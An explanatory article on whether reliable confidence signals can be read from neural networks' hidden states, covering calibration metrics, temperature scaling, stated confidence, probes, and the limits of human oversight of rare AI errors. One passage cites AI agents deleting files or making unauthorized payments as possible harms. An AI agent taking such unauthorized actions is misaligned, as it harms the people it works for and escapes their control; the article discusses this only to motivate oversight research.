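# Can reliable confidence signals be read from inside neural networks?

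## Opacity, confidence and what makes a confidence signal reliable

A confidence signal is a number that estimates how likely an AI system's output is to be correct. Weather forecasters have published similar numbers for decades, and people plan around a 70% chance of rain because anyone can check the forecasters' record. Neural networks, the programs behind almost all current AI, also produce numbers that look like confidence, but these have been less reliable. A language model can give a wrong answer in the same assured tone as a right one, and someone who sees only the text often cannot tell them apart. Some researchers hope to get a better signal from the intermediate numbers a network computes on the way to an answer. Others doubt that those numbers contain the right information.

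### From input to output

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Its *weights* are numbers set during training and fixed afterward, and a large model has billions of them. A language model splits text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by its weights, brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and adds the result to the list. A *hidden state* is the list at one position in the text after one layer. Interpretability researchers call the list, as the layers update it, the *residual stream*. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a paper on locating and editing facts in models, describes it as the main pathway that carries the model's internal representation from layer to layer.

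After the last layer, one more multiplication turns the hidden state into a score $z_k$ for every token $k$ in the vocabulary. These scores are *logits*, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again for the next one.

Even small models produce a large number of internal values. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) studies a model with 2.6 billion weights, 48 layers and 2,048 numbers in each hidden state. The model runs all its layers four times per token, whereas a standard model runs them once. Counting only one pass, it produces 48 × 2,048 = 98,304 numbers per token, or about 49 million for a 500-token answer.

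### Two senses of "black box"

People call such systems black boxes in two senses. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) distinguishes a function too complicated for any human to follow from one that its owner keeps secret.

Companies that sell access to their models over the internet return text and sometimes token probabilities, but as a rule they withhold hidden states, a policy they could change. According to O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model*, Anthropic has never returned token probabilities, OpenAI stopped with its GPT-5 models, and Google returns them only for the twenty most likely tokens. An error message in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* links the restriction to reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Access also changes from release to release. In *Missing logprobs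 support in the newest Gemini models*, a user on Google's forum reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash return no token probabilities, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Outside researchers can therefore read hidden states only in models whose developers publish the weights. Most of the published evidence on internal confidence signals comes from these open-weight models. Many of them are far smaller than the strongest commercial models, and results from small models may not carry over to larger ones.

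Publishing a network's weights doesn't make it less complex. Anyone can print all 49 million numbers in the example above, but none is labeled with what it means. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) names superposition and polysemanticity as key barriers. Roughly, a network packs more concepts into a hidden state than the state has numbers, so any single number takes part in several unrelated concepts. The *logit lens*, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) covers in a survey of the field, gives a partial reading. It applies the network's final step to the hidden state of an earlier layer to show which tokens would come out if the computation stopped there. This can reveal that the word "cat" is on its way several layers before it appears, but not whether "cat" is the right answer.

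A confidence signal can be a single number per answer, and in principle someone could extract that number without understanding the rest of the hidden state. People disagree about whether anyone should rely on a number obtained this way.

### Where to look for confidence

**Token probability** comes free with every answer. Write $r_1$ for the probability of the answer's first token after the question, $r_2$ for that of the second token after the question and the first token, and so on. The model's probability for a whole answer of $T$ tokens is then the product

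$$R = r_1 \times r_2 \times \cdots \times r_T$$

The product of token probabilities shrinks as an answer gets longer, so researchers often take the geometric mean, $R^{1/T}$. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that this is the only signal that exists by construction. It measures how likely a string of words is to come next, not how likely a claim is to be true. If a model can phrase one correct answer in two equally natural ways, each phrasing gets about half the probability.

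**Stated confidence** is what a model writes when asked how sure it is, either as a percentage or in words such as "fairly confident". It is the signal users see, and it can be collected from any model, including those whose internals are secret. It also depends heavily on how the question is asked. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) put the same questions to five small open models in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, a choice among five verbal labels, and an option to pass, where a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two. Rankings by the three formats barely agreed, with correlations of 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25. The models wrote a number of 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, yet they passed in 27% of those cases when given the option, even though passing gives a better expected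 score only when a model is less than two-thirds sure.

**Hidden states** are the remaining place to look for a confidence signal. The usual tool is a *probe*, a small classifier trained on graded examples to predict from the hidden state whether the answer is correct.

Researchers also ask a model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. This measure, called *output consistency*, needs no access to the model's internals, but each sample takes another run, and a model can repeat the same mistake across samples.

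### Scoring a signal on ten answers

Whatever its origin, a signal has to pass the same tests. The basic one is *calibration*: of all answers with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. In symbols, with $\hat{P}$ for the confidence,

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

The table below shows ten invented answers, six right and four wrong, and three signals that someone might have for them.

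| Answer | Right? | Varied signal | Constant signal | Inflated signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| 2 | yes | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| 3 | yes | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| 4 | yes | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| 5 | no | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 6 | yes | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| 7 | no | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 8 | yes | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| 9 | no | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 10 | no | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
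| **ECE** (0 is best) | | 0.06 | 0 | 0.37 |
| **Brier score** (0 is best) | | 0.202 | 0.240 | 0.361 |
| **AUROC** (1 is best) | | 0.73 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts the $N$ answers into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, usually ten or fifteen bins of equal width. It compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

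$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

For the varied signal, the five answers at 0.9 have an accuracy of 0.8, a gap of 0.1. The two at 0.5 have no gap, and the three at 0.3 have an accuracy of 0.33, a gap of 0.033. So the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.033 = 0.06. With ten bins, all the inflated scores land in the top one, where the average confidence is 0.974 and the accuracy 0.6. (Bins narrow enough to separate 0.95 from 0.99 would give 0.386 instead of 0.374. ECE always depends somewhat on the binning.)

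The *Brier score* skips the bins and averages the squared distance between each confidence $\hat{p}_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

A wrong answer given with 0.9 confidence scores 0.81, and a right one scores 0.01. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the overall score equals reliability (a squared version of the calibration gap) minus resolution (how far the groups' accuracies spread around the overall accuracy) plus an uncertainty term that depends only on the task. For the varied signal, that is 0.005 − 0.043 + 0.240 = 0.202. The constant signal has no miscalibration and no resolution, so its score is 0.240.

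AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on the order of the confidence values. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. With the varied signal, the right answer has higher confidence in 14 pairs, equal confidence in 7 and lower confidence in 3. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 17.5/24 = 0.73.

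Kirin's probe scored 0.758 on a set of logic puzzles using only the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, compared with 0.515 for token probability. On another set of questions, token probability combined with simple facts about the question did about as well as the hidden states, so part of the probe's success may come from recognising hard questions.

### Why calibration is not enough

A network that is right 999 times in 1,000 and always reports 99.9% confidence has an ECE of exactly zero, because all its answers fall into one bin where confidence equals accuracy. But its AUROC is 0.5, and someone with time to check ten of the thousand answers has a 1% chance of finding the error, the same as with no signal. Even the Brier score is close to its ideal value of zero, at 0.999 × 0.001 ≈ 0.001, because errors are too rare to raise it much.

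*CALIBER* (2026) and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) both warn about this weakness of ECE and report AUROC next to it for that reason. On 842 questions where they had every signal, Ghosh and colleagues found that stated confidence had the lowest ECE, 0.037, against 0.070 for output consistency. But after calibration, stated confidence mostly stayed near the models' overall accuracy of 28%, and its resolution was half that of output consistency (0.032 against 0.064). Output consistency also had the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171), so choosing by ECE alone would have meant picking the worse signal.

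AUROC can also make a signal look better than it is. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty with ten answers each. A forecaster that always gave 50% confidence scored an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5. One that based its confidence only on the question's difficulty, not on the answer, scored an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. Its confidence scores would help in deciding which questions to send to an expert, but not in choosing between a right and a wrong answer to the same question.

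The inflated column of the table shows the opposite fault, a perfect ranking with badly wrong numbers. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports a similar pattern in several open models, which have high ECE but a strong ability to separate right from wrong answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard AUROC as the less useful measure for deployment, since a ranking does not show whether answers given 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. For finding rare errors, ranking probably matters more than calibration. A batch of graded answers is enough to correct the inflated signal's calibration, by relabelling its 0.99 as "nearly always right" and its 0.95 as "nearly always wrong". Relabelling cannot make a constant signal rank answers, because every answer has the same score.

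### A short history: 2017 and 2023

Two older papers shaped how the field thinks about all this. Both describe networks that are now long out of date.

In 2005, researchers found that the small neural networks of the day gave fairly well calibrated probabilities. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that this was no longer true. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, an old five-layer network had an ECE of 4.85%. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.53%, nearly all of it from overconfidence. Calibration was worse in deeper and wider networks, and in networks trained with some newer methods, though Guo and colleagues did not claim to have proved the cause. Their explanation is that a large network soon classifies almost every training example correctly, after which it can reduce its training loss only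 by pushing its probabilities closer to 1. In one run, the error on new pictures fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities got worse.

Their remedy was *temperature scaling*: divide every logit by one number $T$ before the softmax, so that the confidence becomes

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

and choose $T$ to fit a set of examples that the network did not train on. Suppose the logits are 4, 2 and 1. At $T = 1$ the top class gets 84%, and at $T = 2$ it gets 63%. The predicted class stays the same, so accuracy does not change. On CIFAR-100 this one number brought the deep network's ECE from 16.53% down to 1.26%, while a far more flexible correction with thousands of parameters overfitted and made it worse, at 25.49%.

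Temperature scaling mostly preserves the order of a model's answers by confidence. With more than two classes, a few pairs of answers can swap places, but the method does not aim to improve the separation between right and wrong answers. Corbière, Thome and colleagues made this point in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019), where right and wrong predictions overlapped heavily in confidence and temperature scaling did not separate them. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) finds that rescaling also does not help some current language models. These models put nearly all the probability on a single token, and the gaps between their logits are so large that the remaining differences are mostly noise.

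By 2023 developers were training chatbots on human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. This concentrates probability on popular answers, regardless of how often those answers are right. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the confidence such models state in words is better calibrated than their own probabilities, using about 2,800 trivia, science and common-misconception questions and five chat models. Stated confidence often reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) by about half. For GPT-4 on the trivia questions, the ECE was 0.078 for the model's own probability and 0.024 for its stated confidence. On science questions the ECE fell only from 0.219 to 0.201, but to 0.056 when the model first had to list four possible answers with a probability for each.

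The result became a standard reference for stated confidence, but its scope is limited. The vendors did not release token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues estimated them by asking each question ten times and using the share of the most common answer, which measures output consistency. Claude 1 did worse on science questions when it stated its confidence. On trivia, GPT-4 improved only in calibration. The study also measured how accuracy rises as the model answers only the questions it is more confident about. For GPT-4, this measure fell slightly on trivia, from 0.950 to 0.937, but rose from 0.462 to 0.622 on the misconception questions.

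Later comparisons go both ways. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) finds that, on a hard ten-option test, the stated confidence of small open models is 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and far worse calibrated than their token probabilities. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Damani and colleagues that stated confidence also usually does worse than token probabilities in models trained with reinforcement learning. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, offer a partial explanation for the disagreement. They kept the answers, grades and stated confidence of five open models fixed, and changed only the text in front of the answer when they computed its token probability. Token probability had an average AUROC of 0.57 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.76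 when it followed the prompt that had produced it. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70, so which signal did better depended on the text placed before the answer, which some papers do not report.

Developers now publish little that would settle such questions. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark scores but no calibration figures.

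### What "reliable" means

A reliable confidence signal has to be calibrated when tested on answers that were not used to tune it. It also has to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, ideally when both answer the same question, because Xia and colleagues' simulation shows how well a score can do across different questions by tracking only their difficulty.

A confidence signal also has to stay reliable across new subjects, new wordings, and later versions of the same model. A temperature or a probe fitted to one set of questions may not work on the next. The three formats used by Ghosh and colleagues show how easily a signal can become unreliable when only the way of asking changes.

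Finally, the signal has to catch rare errors without flagging too many correct answers. A signal with a good AUROC can still fail at this, because AUROC averages over every possible threshold. A reviewer needs a low *false-alarm rate*, the share of correct answers that the signal flags as suspect, at a threshold that still catches the errors. Suppose a signal ranks the one wrong answer in a thousand as more suspect than 95% of the right ones. Its AUROC is 0.95, but a reviewer who starts with the most suspect answer still reads about fifty correct ones before reaching the error.

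## The argument that people cannot oversee rare errors without a warning signal

The usual safeguard against AI mistakes is a person who checks the work. If that worked for rare errors, there would be less reason to look for a confidence signal inside a network. The argument that it does not work has six steps:

1. As AI systems improve, their errors become rare, but each error stays costly.
2. People who watch for rare faults stop noticing them, or stop checking.
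3. Checking every output costs more than it saves.
4. So overseers need something that tells them which outputs to check.
5. The outputs themselves do not tell them.
6. So the warning has to come from inside the network.

Most of the experiments bear on step 2. Step 6 has the least support.

### Rare errors that stay costly

Errors are already rare in some routine work. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had the model Claude Haiku 5.5 write one-page briefs with revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies, taken from their official filings. An automatic comparison with the filings found no mistakes in 140 briefs, so the true error rate is between zero and 2.1% at 95% confidence. Errors can still be common on harder tasks.

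The harm from a wrong figure depends on what people do with it, so improving the model does not make each remaining error less harmful. The harm may grow as companies hand over more of the work to agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists deleted files and unauthorized payments among the possible results.

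### Watching for rare faults

In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called the ironies of automation. The more a system can do by itself, the less practice its operator gets and the less the operator knows about what is going on, so the operator is badly prepared when a rare case does need a person. Mitchell and colleagues apply her point to AI agents.

Later research describes *automation complacency*, in which people monitor a system less when it has been reliable, and the related *automation bias*, in which they tend to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong.

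Research on visual search gives another reason to expect people to miss rare errors. Jeremy Wolfe and other psychologists have found that people looking for a target in an image miss it more often when targets are rare, which matters for airport screeners and radiologists. A good AI system's mistakes are also rare, and in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) tested whether people overlook them in the same way.

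Each image held ten letter-like shapes, and participants had to decide whether one of them was a perfect T. A mock model drew a box around the supposed T, or no box to indicate there was none. Because the model was fake, the researchers could set its accuracy exactly, and they used six levels from 50% to 95%. The analysis included 208 people. Overall scores rose with the model's accuracy, from 87% to 97%, while people in an earlier experiment without a model scored 80%.

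When the model put the box around a wrong shape, people could catch the mistake just by looking inside the box. Nearly everyone did when the model was often wrong, but the 95% group did significantly worse than the 50% group. When the model failed to mark a T, people found it less than 70% of the time at every accuracy level. People with no model found about 74% of the Ts.

In a follow-up experiment, people who wrongly accepted a box answered faster than those who rejected it, so they had probably not looked closely. When a T was unmarked, wrong answers took about as long as right ones, which suggests that people searched but did not see it. A warning would help more with the first kind of error than with the second.

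The effect of rarity was less clear in the follow-ups, which used less carefully selected online workers. In one, people caught fewer errors as the model improved, but the trend was not significant. In two others, they caught wrongly placed boxes more often when the model was more accurate. An error rate of 5% is also not very low. Each person in the 95% group saw six mistakes in 120 images, but most of them would have seen none if the model had been wrong once in a thousand images.

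### Why a better system gets less effort

Checking less can also be a reasonable choice. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper, models a recruiter who has to decide whether a candidate is good ($q = 1$) or not ($q = 0$). An AI system supplies a score $s$ between 0 and 1. Its density is $a s^{a-1}$ for good candidates and $a(1-s)^{a-1}$ for the others, where $a$ is the system's precision. At $a = 1$ the score is pure noise. As $a$ grows, scores move toward 1 for good candidates and toward 0 for the rest. If a share $p$ of all candidates is good, Bayes' rule gives the probability that this one is:

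$$P(q=1 \mid s) = \frac{p\,s^{a-1}}{p\,s^{a-1} + (1-p)(1-s)^{a-1}}$$

The recruiter can rely on this probability or study the candidate properly, which takes effort valued at $C$ and always leads to the right decision. A right decision is worth 1, so the extra effort is worthwhile only when the probability lies between $C$ and $1-C$. A more precise system gives probabilities closer to 0 and 1, so the recruiter studies fewer candidates. The table shows the formulas' results when half the candidates are good and $C = 0.1$.

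| Precision $a$ | System alone is wrong | Recruiter studies | Final decisions wrong | System's errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 80% of cases | 1.0% | 96% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 41% | 1.6% | 88% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 10% | 0.7% | 79% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.03% | 73% |

From the first row to the second, the system gets better but the final decisions get worse, which is Dell'Acqua's main theoretical result. In later rows, the system's accuracy more than makes up for the lost human effort.

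In the last row, which matters more for rare errors, the recruiter studies three candidates in a thousand and still catches 73% of the errors, because the score shows which cases are doubtful. If the recruiter saw only a yes or a no and knew the system's overall error rate, the same reasoning would lead them to study every candidate while that rate was above 10% and none once it fell below. The recruiter can handle rare errors only because the model assumes a calibrated confidence signal, which real overseers often lack.

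Dell'Acqua then ran a field experiment with 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 résumés for a software job that needed strong math. The résumés drew on an international survey of adult skills, whose math scores supplied the right answers. Dell'Acqua randomly gave each recruiter either no system or one that was right almost always, 85% of the time, or 75% of the time. The recruiters knew how accurate their system was and practiced on the first 12 résumés. The main analysis covers the other 32 résumés and includes only the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check.

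Recruiters with no system spent about 20 seconds on each résumé. Those with the 75% system spent 9 or 10 seconds more, while those with the 85% system spent about as long as those with none. Recruiters with the 85% system also followed its advice more often, roughly 74% of the time, compared with 53% for those with the 75% system.

The effect on accuracy is much weaker. On a ten-point scale that combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, the group with the worse system scored higher, with a p-value of about 0.05. When decisions were scored only as right or wrong, the gap was one percentage point, with a p-value of about 0.5. Recruiters with the 85% accurate system were right only about 74% of the time, so they would have done better by always following it. The experiment is good evidence that people put less effort into checking a better system, but poor evidence that this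 let through errors they would otherwise have caught. It also did not test rare errors, since even the better system was wrong 15% of the time.

### Supervising a coding agent

A newer study, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to how people now use AI. It gave 36 people six short Python tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had an error that made the supplied checks fail. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the checks. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

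Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, people went beyond the required checks, but often only with something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example. In 40 cases they tested something specific to the task. This produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases, and in 30 they understood what they saw. One task asked for a running total of a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. The supplied example looked fine, but testing a charge together with an equal refund would have exposed the mistake, because the balance should have been zero.

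This makes step 4 look a little optimistic. A low confidence score on the whole program might have made people take longer, and people spent longer on tasks where they caught the defect (10.8 minutes) than on tasks where they missed it (5.8 minutes). But nobody would have known from the score to try a refund. The study also provides little evidence about rare errors, since four of every six tasks began with faulty code. It shows that people miss plausible errors even when errors are common.

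### Can training, rotation or the law keep people alert?

One objection to step 2 is that an overseer's attention can be managed. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's output and checking whether the overseer catches them. A missed error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They also suggest enforced breaks, shifts, and rotation between AI-assisted and unassisted work, which would keep the overseer's skills in use. Their position paper does not test these measures together.

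Other results give the idea some support. In Matzen and colleagues' follow-up with a 90% accurate model, people noticed more of its errors when a larger share of them were easy to spot. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If alertness fades that fast, managers would have to plant errors often. Raising the error rate a reviewer sees from one in a thousand to one in twenty would take about fifty planted errors per thousand outputs, and someone would have to make sure none of them reached a customer. Planted errors also don't reduce the cost in step 3, because the reviewer still has to read everything.

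European law also relies on attentive people. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, including some used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, these systems must be designed so that human overseers can monitor for anomalies, interpret outputs, disregard or reverse them, and intervene. For systems that identify people, at least two competent people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

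The article also names automation bias, requiring the company that provides a system to enable overseers to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, write that this appears to be the first EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. They doubt that awareness is enough, because the bias depends partly on motivation and workplace organization, which the provider does not control. The organization that uses the system must assign competent overseers but has no duty to enable their awareness of the bias. Enforcement would also be hard, because proving that an overseer was biased often requires knowing the right decision.

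Matzen and colleagues' last experiment gives a rough idea of how much a reminder can help. People caught more of the model's mistakes when told to look out for them than when told only to sort every image correctly. Even with the reminder, they found fewer than half of the unmarked Ts.

None of the abilities required by Article 14 depends on a system marking its own doubtful outputs. The EU has also postponed the article's duties until 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

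### What it costs to check everything

Even a perfectly attentive reviewer would take time. In GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, an expert needs 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI system's version. Lijo calculates from these figures that, even if the system worked instantly, having an expert review every output would be at most 3.7 times faster than having the expert do the tasks alone.

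Whether a full check pays depends on three numbers: the minutes $V$ that it takes, the share $q$ of outputs that are wrong, and the minutes $c$ that an error costs if it escapes. If the check finds every error and repairs take no time, it pays when

$$q \times c > V, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{V}{c}.$$

In Lijo's experiment, a brief had nine lines to look up, each stated to take 3 minutes, so a full check took 27 minutes. Each missed error meant a loss of 600 minutes. Checking therefore saves time only when the error rate is above 27/600 = 4.5%. Checking a hundred briefs takes 2,700 minutes, which prevents a loss of 6,000 minutes at an error rate of 10% but only 600 minutes at 1%.

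The threshold also shows a tension between steps 1 and 3. With one error in a thousand briefs, a full check is still worthwhile if an escaped error causes more than 27,000 minutes (450 hours) of work. A deleted database might well cause that much. For errors this serious, step 3 fails and people should check everything, however tedious. The argument is strongest for errors that are too serious to ignore, yet too rare or too minor to justify a full check of every output.

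Lijo also gives a version in which checking can be partial. An error takes $\kappa$ minutes to find on average, and the chance of having found it after $V$ minutes is $1 - e^{-V/\kappa}$. Repairing it takes $R$ minutes. The first minute of checking finds an error with a probability of about $q/\kappa$ and then saves $c - R$ minutes, so checking is worth starting only if the error rate is above

$$q^\dagger = \frac{\kappa}{c-R}.$$

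Above that rate, the best checking time is $V^* = \kappa \ln(q/q^\dagger)$. If an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair and 600 to deal with if it escapes, $q^\dagger$ is about 0.85%. A worker who follows this rule checks less as the system improves, and lets errors through at a constant rate of 0.85% until the system is good enough to need no checking. By this account, some workers who seem complacent are checking the right amount.

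It is correct only if the worker knows the error rate. In the same example, a worker who believes the system errs ten times less often than it does loses 33.5 minutes per task when the true rate is high enough for some checking to remain worthwhile. A worker who believes it errs ten times more often than it does loses about 7 minutes. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.85%, someone has to check 352 outputs and find no errors.

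Lijo tested some of this with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, rather than people. Its prompt stated the costs and the error rate of the drafts. When the stated rate was correct, the reviewer behaved much as the 4.5% threshold suggests. At 2%, it checked nothing in three-quarters of reviews. At 5%, it checked every line in 54% of them, and from 10% upward it did so in all of them. In another test, 30% of the drafts had a wrong figure, but the prompt gave the rate as 3%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained an error, compared with none when the prompt gave the true rate. These tests show that one model can use the costs and error rate in its prompt to decide how much to check, but they don't directly measure how people behave when nobody gives them those numbers.

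### Which outputs should people check?

If people cannot check everything well, and often should not try, they need a way to choose what to check. The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a 2026 summary of Dell'Acqua's experiment, recommends confidence displays and deliberate uncertainty signals for borderline cases. Whether such displays improve people's decisions is a separate empirical question.

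Step 5 is the claim that the outputs do not already provide this information. The silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fit that claim, since the code looked plausible and passed its checks. The results for small models in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment also fit, since the confidence in their outputs was nearly always 90 or higher.

But an agent produces far more text than its final answer. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original mistake typically came about a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, a later message or observation contradicted it before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on the contradiction. In many of these failures, a careful reader of the full record could have found a warning without looking at any hidden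 states. However, the study covers only failed runs, so it does not measure how often successful runs contain apparent contradictions. A reader who stopped at every one might raise many false alarms.

Besides assuming that the visible text does not show which outputs are doubtful, Step 6 assumes that no outside check, such as a software test, a database lookup or a second model, could identify them. It also assumes that overseers have to judge outputs one at a time. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe oversight in layers. One person corrects individual outputs, while developers watch for patterns over days or weeks and retrain or redesign the system. Automated warnings can support either layer, and this arrangement does not require them to come from hidden states. Developers working at the slower layer cannot stop the first serious error, but they can reduce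 the number that follow.

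## The view that a usable confidence signal can already be read from hidden states

Some researchers think networks already compute some measure of how likely they are to be right, and that overconfidence is mainly a fault in reporting. On this view, the hidden states separate solid answers from guesses, but users can't see this difference in the text. If so, a warning about doubtful answers would be easy to supply. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, a July 2026 paper on a model that predicts news events, calls overconfidence "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report".

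### Why a network might track its own correctness

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, gave one reason to expect a confidence signal in hidden states. A language model learns to predict what comes next in a text, which depends partly on whether the last sentence was true. After "The sun orbits the Earth", the writer may well call this an old misconception, whereas a remark about other planets is more likely after "The Earth orbits the sun". A network that predicts both continuations well has to treat the two sentences differently, so its hidden states should differ too.

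A model can still write the false sentence because it picks one word at a time and cannot take any back. In one example from the paper, the sentence begins "Pluto is the smallest". "Smallest" is plausible, since Pluto used to be the smallest planet, but few true sentences start that way. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 went on to call Pluto the smallest dwarf planet in the solar system, which is false.

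When asked the same question repeatedly, a model will give the same answer if it has learned it well and varying answers if it is guessing. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, argue that this variability is a property of the model itself, so it should be easier to find in the hidden states than truth, which depends on the outside world.

Training may explain why a model's stated confidence leaves this information out. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* that the usual reinforcement learning for reasoning models rewards only a correct final answer. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and abstaining is treated the same as a mistake, so the reward doesn't push stated confidence toward the real success rate. They also cite a 2026 result by Kumaran that stated confidence predicts whether a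 model will submit an answer or abstain far better than it predicts whether the answer is right. If stated confidence mostly measures willingness to commit, rescaling it cannot add the missing information.

### How to train a probe

All this makes a signal plausible. Looking for one with a probe takes six steps:

1. Ask the model several thousand questions with known answers, and save its responses.
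2. Grade each response as right ($y = 1$) or wrong ($y = 0$).
3. Record the hidden state $h$ at one layer and one position, for example at the last token before the answer.
4. Fit a formula that turns $h$ into a probability of being right, without changing the model.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for other layers and positions, and keep the version that does best on a separate set of validation questions.
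6. Test that version on questions that played no part in the earlier steps.

The formula is usually logistic regression:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $w$ holds one weight for each number in the hidden state, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting means choosing $w$ and $b$ to make the average loss small. The loss is $-\ln p$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-p)$ for a wrong one.

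Suppose a hidden state had only three numbers, and the training set had one right answer with $h = (2, 0.5, 1)$ and one wrong answer with $h = (0.5, 1.5, 1)$. Fitting starts with all weights at zero, so both answers get a probability of 0.5. One step of gradient descent, with a step size of 1, adds $(y - p)h$ to the weights for each answer, and $y - p$ to $b$:

$$w = 0.5 \times (2, 0.5, 1) - 0.5 \times (0.5, 1.5, 1) = (0.75, -0.5, 0), \qquad b = 0.5 - 0.5 = 0$$

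For the right answer, $w \cdot h$ is now 0.75 × 2 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25, which gives a probability of 0.78. For the wrong one, it is −0.375, which gives 0.41. For a new answer with $h = (1, 1, 3)$, it is 0.25, which gives 0.56. The third number was the same in both training answers, so its weight is zero, and the new answer's unusual value of 3 does not affect the probability.

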